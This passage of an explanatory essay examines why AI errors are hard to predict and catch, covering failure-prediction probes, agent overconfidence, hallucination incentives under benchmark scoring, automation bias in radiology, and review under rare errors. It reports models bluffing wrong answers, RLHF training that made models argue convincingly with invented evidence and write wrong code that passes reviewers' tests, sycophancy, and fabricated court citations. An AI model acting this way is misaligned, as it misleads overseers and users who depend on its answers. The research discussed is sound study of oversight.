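On familiar tasks, the Llama assessor ranked questions as well as the demand ratings did. The advantage of the ratings showed on unfamiliar material, where the embeddings became useless. All three assessors did worse on new benchmarks, and their forecasts declined most for models that reason at length. For OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, the demand-based AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think the main cause is a lack of data, because their benchmarks make quite different demands and include few questions that the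 best models get wrong. They expect wider coverage to close the gap, which is plausible but still a hypothesis.

These AUROCs also come from a very mixed set of questions, including some that nearly any model can answer and some that few can. Cases that differ this much are easier to rank. Motor insurance claims are much more alike, so the same method might well do worse at the insurer. Similarity among questions may also partly explain why the PredictaBoard assessors, which were tested on a single question set, did so poorly.

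Nature published the work on general scales in 2026. *ADeLe*, a summary on Microsoft's website, reports that the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. Accuracy is a poor measure of such forecasts. GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right in the 2025 version of the study, so an assessor that always predicted success would have been 71% accurate. For the insurer's program, an assessor that did the same would be 99% accurate but would miss every mistake.

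### Signals inside the model

A language model processes the question before it writes the first word of its answer, which produces a large set of numbers, called activations, inside the network. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fitted weight and adds up the results to get a score. If the score predicts whether the answer will be right, the activations contain some information about whether the model will answer correctly before it begins to answer.

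Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found such information in three families of openly available models. Their probes, trained on trivia questions, also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, and did so better than the models' own stated predictions. When a model answered "I don't know", the probe had usually given it a low chance of success.

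A developer can also train a model to estimate its own chance of answering correctly. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate the probability that they knew the answer to a question before proposing one. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, this worked reasonably well but had trouble with new kinds of task, as assessors do.

Reasoning makes early prediction harder. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort. At the high setting, a linear probe predicted whether the majority of five answers would be right with an AUROC of only 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76, so some of the information was still present but couldn't be captured by a weighted sum. But in predicting the exact share of answers that would be right, the flexible probe's performance fell more at high effort than the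 linear probe's did. The longer a model works on a question, the more its success may depend on what happens during its reasoning.

Most buyers also cannot build probes themselves. An insurer that rents a model over the internet normally sees only the model's output, so it would depend on the developer to build the probe and share the score.

### Predicting what agents will do

Agents don't always get the same result when they repeat a task. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran each task with agents that operate a desktop computer. They traced the inconsistency to randomness during the run, unclear instructions, and changes in the agent's approach between runs. Clearer instructions might remove some of the inconsistency, but the rest limits how accurate any forecast made from the task alone can be. For example, if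 an agent succeeds in nine out of ten runs on every task, nobody can tell in advance which run will fail.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents predict their own success on 100 programming tasks, which typically required changes to several files. Before any work began, another agent built on the same model explored the code, without changing or running it, and estimated the chance of success. The AUROC, which measures how well the estimates separated successes from failures (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures are very uncertain because there were only 100 tasks. The plausible range for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.50 to 0.75, so it may have been no better than guessing. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99%, but it succeeded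 on 22% of the tasks.

Asking for new estimates when the agent was a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through its work did not help much. Confidence fell during 97% of tasks for Claude Opus 4.5 and 71% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. Estimates made after the work was finished tended to be worse than those made beforehand. They also show that calibration is much easier to fix than discrimination. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard rescaling cut the calibration error of the final estimates from 0.42 to 0.01, but it could not improve their ranking of the tasks, which had an AUROC of 0.58.

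Agents that search the web for answers present a similar problem. *Last Step Matters* (2026) examined three warning signals: the agent's stated confidence, the probabilities it assigns to the words it produces, and how well repeated attempts agree. It concludes that uncertainty early in a long task can't predict failure. These agents often abandon one line of search for another, so uncertainty about the first may have little to do with the final answer.

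Some published figures for predicting agent failure may also be inflated. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that a predictor can get a high score by recognizing hard tasks, even if it can't tell a good run from a bad run of the same task. Suppose an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs on one task and one of ten on another, and a predictor bases its scores only on which task is being run. Its AUROC over the 20 runs is 0.90, even though it gives every run of the same task the same score. Such a predictor is good enough for deciding whether to give the agent a task, but it can't help decide whether to stop a run halfway through.

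*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes training agents to warn when they are likely to fail. With every action, the agent also estimates the chance, from 0 to 100, that the whole task will succeed. Training compares this estimate with the final result rather than with the correctness of the current step, because a long task usually has many valid routes and a step can rarely be judged right or wrong by itself. The study also separates real foresight from what the agent could infer from the task's difficulty or how much of it is done.

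### Rare failures and unfamiliar cases

The systems in these studies fail often. Even o1, the most accurate model in the work on general scales, got 16% of the questions wrong, and the programming agents failed on about two-thirds or more of their tasks. The insurer's program fails on only 1% of its claims, and rarer failures are harder to predict.

Part of the reason is that as failures become rarer, a larger share of flags are false. The predictor in the opening example flags 60% of the claims that go wrong and 4.4% of those that go right. If the program improves until it gets only 0.1% of claims wrong, the same predictor will flag six of the ten failures in 10,000 claims, along with about 444 correct claims. Its AUROC is unchanged, but the supervisor now has to redo about 75 flagged claims for each mistake she finds, up from about eight. She may reasonably start skimming the flagged claims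 or stop checking them.

A predictor also has less to learn from when failures are rare. To collect 100 examples of failure at an error rate of 1%, the insurer must check about 10,000 decisions. At 0.1%, it must check about 100,000. The checks must also be accurate, because any mistake the checkers miss will train the predictor to treat a bad decision as a good one. Testing the predictor requires just as much checking. The ranges in the programming study were wide even with dozens of successes and dozens of failures, and a test with ten failures would be much less precise.

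An assessor can also become less accurate when the cases change. It learns which features went with failure in the past, and a new type of policy or a change in the law may bring features it has never seen. In the study of general scales, the best assessor's AUROC was 0.09 lower on new benchmarks than on familiar tasks. If the insurer's predictor dropped by the same amount, from 0.92 to 0.83, it would catch about 37 of 100 failures instead of 60, with the same 500 flags and the same assumption about bell curves. The supervisor couldn't detect this drop from the flags alone, so she would have to redo some of the unflagged claims as well.

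A new version of the program also makes the old record of successes and failures out of date. Retraining an assessor on demand ratings took Zhou and colleagues only four seconds per model on an ordinary computer chip. Collecting a new record is slower, because the insurer has to run the new version on thousands of its own claims and have someone work out the right decision for each.

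## Why do wrong AI answers look like right ones?

Even if no forecast can identify the risky cases, a supervisor can still check the finished answers for signs of trouble, which human work often contains. An assessor who is unsure about a claim may take a long time over it, write "it would appear that the policy applies", or leave out the calculation. These are not mistakes about the claim, but they are useful signs because they tend to have the same causes as mistakes. A person who is tired, rushed or out of her depth usually writes worse as well as deciding worse.

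People who don't know a subject tend not to know its vocabulary. Someone who writes three fluent paragraphs on subrogation, an insurer's right to recover its costs from whoever caused the loss, has probably handled such claims. The same paragraphs from a language model are much weaker evidence of knowledge, because a model can reproduce a specialist's style without getting the facts right.

### Style is easier to learn than facts

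In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for this gap. Hallucinations are plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. The researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Spelling, grammar and the tone of a business letter follow patterns that recur throughout the collection, so the model learns them very well. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out one that is missing from the documents, but it has still learned that the words "was born on" come before a date.

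Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by comparing generating with sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half randomly chosen falsehoods, and count a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then, roughly,

$$\text{error rate when generating} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{error rate when sorting}$$

If the training documents contained none of the birthdays in question, the model can't tell correct birthdays from incorrect ones better than chance, and nearly every birthday it generates will be false. This holds even if the documents contain no errors. It assumes that the model is calibrated in a certain weak sense, which pretrained models usually are.

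"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how often a model will lack a fact. If 20 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, about 20% of her next sightings should be of species new to her. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, though it should hardly ever misspell a month.

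The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Developers also train their models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements, so the fact that models still hallucinate needs further explanation.

### Marking that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to judge their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. A model with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average if it guesses and zero if it abstains. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave only partial credit.

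A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, 2026), compares two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. Most people would rather have GPT-5-mini as an assistant, but o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy because it answered slightly more questions correctly.

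Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The examiner chooses a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the chance of being right is $q$, the average score for answering is

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $q$ is greater than $t$.

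With $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 version misprints it as 2.) A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 points and loses 0.6 on average, so answering is worth 0.2. At 70% it gains 0.7 and loses 0.9, so it should abstain. The table gives the average score for answering under four marking schemes:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 ($t$ = 0.5) | Penalty 3 ($t$ = 0.75) | Penalty 9 ($t$ = 0.9) |
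|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3 |
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT once used them. Kalai and colleagues add that test instructions should state the penalty to the model, as an exam's do for students, and that the well-known benchmarks should adopt the scheme. They argue that a separate hallucination test would do little if nine other tests still rewarded bluffing.

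### Tests of the proposal

For the Nature version, the researchers put SimpleQA's questions to four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary marking the safeguard cut errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared about the headline figure would have left it out. When the prompt stated the scoring, all four models scored better with the safeguard at every penalty. (With no penalty, where abstaining makes no sense, the model picked the better of its two answers instead.)

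The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. At a penalty of 3, the instructions called for an answer only when the model was at least 75% likely to be right. A negative score at that penalty means fewer than three right answers for each wrong one, so the models were right on less than 75% of the questions they answered.

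A developer could also train a model on the penalty formula. Wu and colleagues tried this with a threshold that varied from question to question, but their model gave about as many wrong answers at a high threshold as at a low one. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the training method adjusts scores. The method samples several answers to each question, subtracts their average score from each score, and divides the result by the spread of the scores. Suppose six of eight sampled answers are right and two are wrong. After the division, each right answer counts as +0.58 and each wrong one as −1.73 whether the penalty was 1 or 9, so the size of the penalty has no effect on what the model learns.

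He and colleagues left out the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, where the penalties would otherwise have dominated the training. This time, raising the stated target from 10% to 90% made a small open model decline more questions, about 49% instead of 19% on average over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. Per 100 questions, the model gave roughly 16 fewer wrong answers and 14 fewer right ones.

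*I-CALM* (2026) describes the pay-offs in an existing model's prompt instead of training the model. But prompts can make a model too cautious. In a small test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), instructions to abstain stopped GPT-4o from giving unsupported answers, but it also declined 10% of the questions that had an answer.

A penalty can only discourage answers to which the model gives a low probability. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that wrong answers can come from familiar human misconceptions as well as from guessing. If a model gives a popular myth a 95% chance of being true, it will repeat the myth under every scheme in the table above.

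It is also unclear how much of the guessing comes from the way tests are marked. Kalai and colleagues prove that right-or-wrong marking rewards guesses. They also reprint OpenAI charts in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its success rate after pretraining, but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred outputs. Human raters who like confident answers could therefore encourage guessing too. And OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its older model was slightly more accurate on SimpleQA, so developers evidently don't optimize for accuracy alone. The incentive argument seems a sound reason to change the tests, but how much this would reduce hallucination is still unknown.

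### What the model computes, states and conveys

"The model is confident" can refer to the model's internal probability, the confidence it states, or the confidence a reader infers. Suppose the claims program rejects a claim. Its internal probability that the rejection is right might be 55%, while its written answer might be that the policy "clearly excludes" the damage. A reader judging by the whole answer, including its tone and detail, might infer 90% confidence. The program could therefore be well calibrated internally and still mislead readers.

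In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the probability a model assigns to its answer with readers' confidence in that answer. They used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 on multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o on trivia. For multiple choice, they took the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and took the probability it gave to "true". They then showed 122 people the questions and the models' explanations, without these probabilities, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

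On the multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.59 or 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for the insurer, a supervisor who rechecked the 500 least convincing of 10,000 decisions would find about nine of the 100 mistakes. If she could instead choose which 500 to recheck using the program's internal probabilities, and those worked as well as the models' did, she would find about 24.

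In a second experiment, another 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and the shortest version had nine, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". People were less confident in an answer when the explanation expressed doubt. They also trusted longer explanations more, but were no better at spotting wrong answers with them. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest ones, which the researchers treat as no difference.

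Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, so that doubtful answers sounded doubtful. Readers' estimates came closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers did not improve. Most of them lacked the knowledge to do better than the model, and when they overruled it they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answers they had rejected. Wording that accurately reflects a model's doubt is useful mainly to someone who can find the right answer another way, as the supervisor at the insurer can.

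The models are now old. The researchers also chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so between a third and a half of the answers were wrong. Readers of a system that is right 99% of the time would have less reason to doubt it and far fewer errors to find. The finding about length probably applies better to newer, more accurate systems, because it concerns how people read.

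### An economics exam with irrelevant details

In 2026 the economist Piyush Akimitsu tested how an answer's appearance changes when the reasoning behind it goes wrong. For *Wrong and More Confident*, he wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with a single correct answer. He also wrote a second version of each with a red herring, a passage typically 37 words long that looked relevant but didn't affect the solution. He gave every version to 38 language models five times, sometimes asking for a full explanation, and collected 45,402 scored responses.

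The models got 59% of the problems right without the red herring. Adding it lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Models that reason at length before answering were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell about as much as that of the others.

Among responses where the prompt asked for an explanation, the damage was almost entirely to the substance:

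| | Without red herring | With red herring |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning matches the worked solution | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Response contains an explanation | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Final answer follows from the reasoning shown | 85.9% | 84.6% |

A marker who checked only for a complete explanation and a conclusion that followed from it would have noticed almost nothing wrong. Response times didn't reveal the problem either. People often slow down when they are confused, but with the red herring the models used about the same computing effort and responded slightly faster.

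Two checks support these figures, even though another language model did most of the marking. A second model gave the same marks on 97.6% of a sample, and the drop in accuracy was larger, at 21 points, on the 7,434 responses that a fixed rule could mark.

In a separate exchange, the models also rated the difficulty of every problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The red herring cut accuracy from 67% to 49% on the quarter of problems that a model had rated easiest, but only from 38% to 32% on the quarter it had rated hardest. Akimitsu concludes that the damage is worst where the model is most confident, on problems that a reviewer is also least likely to check.

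Much of that contrast arises because a model that never solves a problem can't do worse when someone adds a red herring. Models had failed every attempt at the clean version in 42% of the hardest-rated cases but only 14% of the easiest-rated ones. When Akimitsu left those cases out, the link between rated ease and damage weakened, and it was no longer statistically clear once he also removed problems that models rarely solved. Some of the link may be real, since models lost about a quarter of their correct answers in the easiest-rated group and about a sixth in the hardest-rated group. The safer conclusion is that models are no less vulnerable to red herrings on problems rated easy.

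The words "more confident" in the title are also too strong. No model stated how likely its answer was to be right. The models rated the versions with red herrings 0.18 points easier on average, a tiny difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The experiment does show well that a wrong answer can have all the signs of a careful right one.

Repeating the question gave one faint sign that an answer was wrong. With the red herring, models that reason by default changed their answers slightly more often across the five attempts. Models with no reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer, so asking them again would have made the error look more trustworthy.

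### Calibration and abstention in 2026

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of work by Kalai and colleagues, says that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. Models from 2026 differ greatly in how often they abstain. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, reports a "hallucination rate", the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it doesn't get right. The website Live in the Future gives rates of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

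GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right. It gave wrong answers to 86% of the rest, or about 37 questions in 100, and declined to answer only about six. These figures are second-hand and come from a single test, and all three companies have since released newer models. Still, the rates ranged from 36% to 86% among leading systems, which suggests that a model's tendency to give a wrong answer instead of declining depends a lot on how its developer trains it, and that greater general ability doesn't remove it.

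Results for stated confidence were similarly mixed. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, it had become better calibrated but not always a better guide to which answers were wrong. A supervisor should therefore check, on her own cases, how often a model's confident answers are wrong before relying on its stated confidence.

### Confident people

Human errors don't always come with warning signs. Ruth writes "check this?" in the margin only when she suspects a problem. If she learned a rule wrongly in her first week, she will apply it quickly and neatly for years without flagging it. The misconceptions that models repeat came from people, who also state them without hesitation.

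People also bluff. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who write plausible exam answers they have little confidence in. They think people learn not to bluff once they are outside school, where someone who invents a birthday is soon embarrassed. That is true when feedback is quick, but an assessor who wrongly rejects claims from customers who never appeal may get no feedback, and her confidence can grow with every file. Some experts also write and speak well even when they are wrong, while a careful assessor working in her second language may seem less reliable than she is.

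Neither the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments nor the markers in Akimitsu's judged any human answers for comparison. The results show that AI answers give weak cues to their errors, but not how much stronger the cues in a professional's finished report would be. Human errors may be easier to spot mostly because of cues outside the report, such as a long pause, a draft with crossings-out, or Ruth's answer and expression when asked how sure she is. Some of these cues disappear when people draft with a language model, because their mistakes may then appear in the model's fluent prose.

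## Why do human reviewers miss AI errors?

Reviewers sometimes miss an error even when they have all the information they need to find it. Suppose the insurer's supervisor is reviewing a rejected claim with the policy open in front of her, and the policy plainly covers the damage. She may still approve the rejection because she saw the program's decision before forming her own, because its last few hundred decisions were all correct, or because its explanation was persuasive.

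### Following wrong advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the evidence in 2010 and attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), their review showed that people are especially likely to accept a machine's advice without checking it when they have a lot to think about.

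In 2004, Alberdi and three colleagues at City University in London published an early test of a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays) for the reader to look at again. Twenty readers used the program while judging 60 sets of mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to decide which women to call back for more tests. The researchers had picked the cases so that the program's marks were wrong for half of the cancers. Another 19 readers judged the same films without any marks. The readers with the program found fewer cancers, and the gap was widest for the cancers that the program had failed to mark correctly. Readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that there was no cancer.

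The City University group later analysed a larger trial with 50 readers. The program's marks slightly improved most readers' detection of the easier cancers. But the six readers who were best at telling cancers from healthy tissue detected the difficult cancers roughly 15 percentage points less often with the program than without it.

Such marks can also help. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read old mammograms that earlier readers had judged clear, some from women who were later diagnosed with cancer. With the program's marks, they identified the cancer in 42% of readings, compared with 32% without them, but they called back 24% of the healthy women instead of 17%. The gains seem to disappear in ordinary use. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* cites a study of 323,973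 women in which radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with computer marks and 87.3% without.

The most striking figures come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, and beside each one they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers had made the ratings up. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

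| Radiologists | AI rating correct | AI rating wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The protection reviewers get from experience varies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% when they read the same scans without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both with and without the AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

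Faulty advice from a language model misled physicians in a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. Qazi and colleagues asked 44 physicians, who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI, to diagnose six written cases with ChatGPT's advice available. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those physicians' diagnostic accuracy was about 73%, compared with about 85% for those given sound advice.

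Neither this trial nor the table shows how well the doctors would have done alone. Some of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice. The City University study avoids this problem because its second group had no program. So does a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes. Clinicians in that study became less accurate when they saw recommendations from a systematically biased AI, and images explaining the AI's reasoning did not correct this. Warnings may not help much either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes clinicians who followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

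Wrong advice did much less harm in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomized trial in which pathologists worked both with and without a model's help. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the researchers counted 12 readings in which a pathologist went wrong by adopting the model's error. They report this as 0.2% of all readings, but pathologists could only adopt an error in the 120 readings where the model made one, which makes the rate 10%. That is still far better than the result in Dratsch's experiment, perhaps because the pathologists were using a real system on slides they could judge for themselves.

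### Looking for rare errors

The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw a wrong suggestion in 12 of 40 cases, so they had many more chances to learn to distrust the system than a reviewer of a good system gets, because its errors are rare. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues tested how the rarity of a target affects visual searches, such as those for weapons in luggage X-rays. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that searchers missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

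Signal detection theory explains how this can happen while people's eyesight and knowledge stay the same. Imagine that a reviewer's impression of each answer is a number, which is higher the more suspicious the answer looks. For correct answers the numbers form a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For wrong answers they form an identical curve centred on $d'$, so a larger $d'$ means that she is better at telling the two apart. She reports an error whenever the number is above a threshold $\lambda$. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, then

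$$\text{catch rate} = \Phi(d' - \lambda), \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \Phi(-\lambda)$$

Raising the threshold lowers both rates. If the reviewer wants to make as few wrong calls as possible, and a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, her best threshold is

$$\lambda = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

where $e$ is the system's error rate. As errors become rarer, the last term grows and she should demand more evidence before she reports one. With $d' = 2.5$, her results in 10,000 answers would be:

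| System's error rate | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 11% | 528 |
| 10% | 64% | 1.7% | 355 |
| 1% | 28% | 0.1% | 72 |

So a more accurate system can lower its reviewer's catch rate without making her less able or careful. She still misses fewer errors in total, but in this example, cutting the system's error rate from 10% to 1% reduces missed errors only about fivefold. Real people don't shift their thresholds this far. Wolfe's searchers still found 70% of targets at 1% prevalence, and a reviewer who knows that a missed error is much worse than a false alarm should set a lower threshold for flagging errors.

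Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test whether searchers' thresholds change when targets are rare. Thresholds rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. Searchers' ability to tell targets from other things changed by 0.13, which could easily be chance. The researchers found no clear difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners.

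The effect may be smaller outside the laboratory. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that unimpressive results went unpublished. The shift was also larger when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, and a claims supervisor seldom gets such feedback. In some experiments without feedback, on cancer cells and on road hazards, people's thresholds did not reliably rise. In other tasks, people without feedback lowered their thresholds and began to count borderline cases that they had earlier let pass. A supervisor who has found nothing wrong for weeks might therefore start objecting to sound decisions.

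On the other hand, rare targets appeared in 2% to 5% of images in most of the experiments, and some real targets are much rarer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that screening finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North America. All 62 comparisons also involved searching images. Reading a model's reasoning is a different task, and it is unknown how much rarity matters there.

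One mammography study shows the effects of both rarity and AI advice. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a set of mammograms that contained far more cancers than usual. Without AI, they found many more of the cancers than the original screening had and raised many more false alarms, as the threshold account predicts. They also knew that no patient depended on their answers, which may have made them more willing to raise an alarm. With AI support, they found 7% fewer cancers, correctly cleared 28% more of the healthy women, and took 13 seconds per examination instead of 21.

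### Answers that win approval

The radiologists' AI was not trained to be persuasive, but developers often train language models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people approve some wrong answers because they sound good, this training can reward the language model for sounding good even when it is wrong.

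Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes errors harder to catch. They trained a small Llama model to answer questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They used two reward models, one built from people's judgements of similar arguments and one from the general preferences of chatbot users. They trained a second model to write short programs, but had too few human judgements for this task. They had noticed that people usually check a program with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each program.

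People then judged the answers from before and after this training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes for each story question and could consult the story. Ten students with experience in programming had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The researchers paid more for correct judgements. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers, counting only the questions that the model got wrong both times:

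| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, rewarded by judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, rewarded by general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training hardly made the models more accurate. With the first reward model, readers misjudged 58.5% of the story answers, which is worse than random guessing. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the errors.

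Before the training, the story model's errors were often easy to spot because it defended one answer and then switched to the other, or made up irrelevant evidence. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence more convincing. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the reader cited them as the reason for agreeing. Wrong programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on tests, and some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote. Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector, a probe of the model's internal activations. It was almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than guessing on these programs.

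Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the experiment's code. During training, the software cut the stories so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward models didn't receive the stories, so they could score arguments only on whether they sounded right. A model that can't find the answer, and would get no extra reward for finding it, can learn only to sound convincing. The software also cut short about a third of the programming problems, and a limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that students found hard to read.

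Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with general preferences, using a newer Llama model and giving both it and the reward model the full story. This time training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the other two versions or ask people to judge the new answers, so it is unknown whether the remaining errors had become more persuasive. Wen's team defended the missing information as realistic, because human judges often don't have the whole text either.

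Given this criticism, the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) relies too heavily on it as a case of a "performance illusion". But real people did accept the wrong answers, and the table still shows what can happen when a model is rewarded for approval on questions that it can't answer and its judges can't check. That situation could become more common as developers give models harder work. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that it has happened in real products that learned from users' reactions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a related problem, in which training on people's preferences makes a model more inclined to agree with the user, so a reviewer who hints at what she expects may get an answer that confirms it.

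### Invented court cases

People miss some errors that anyone could check in a minute. When language models write legal arguments, they sometimes cite court decisions that don't exist. In the first famous example, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited at least six invented decisions. When the judge and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers handed in copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

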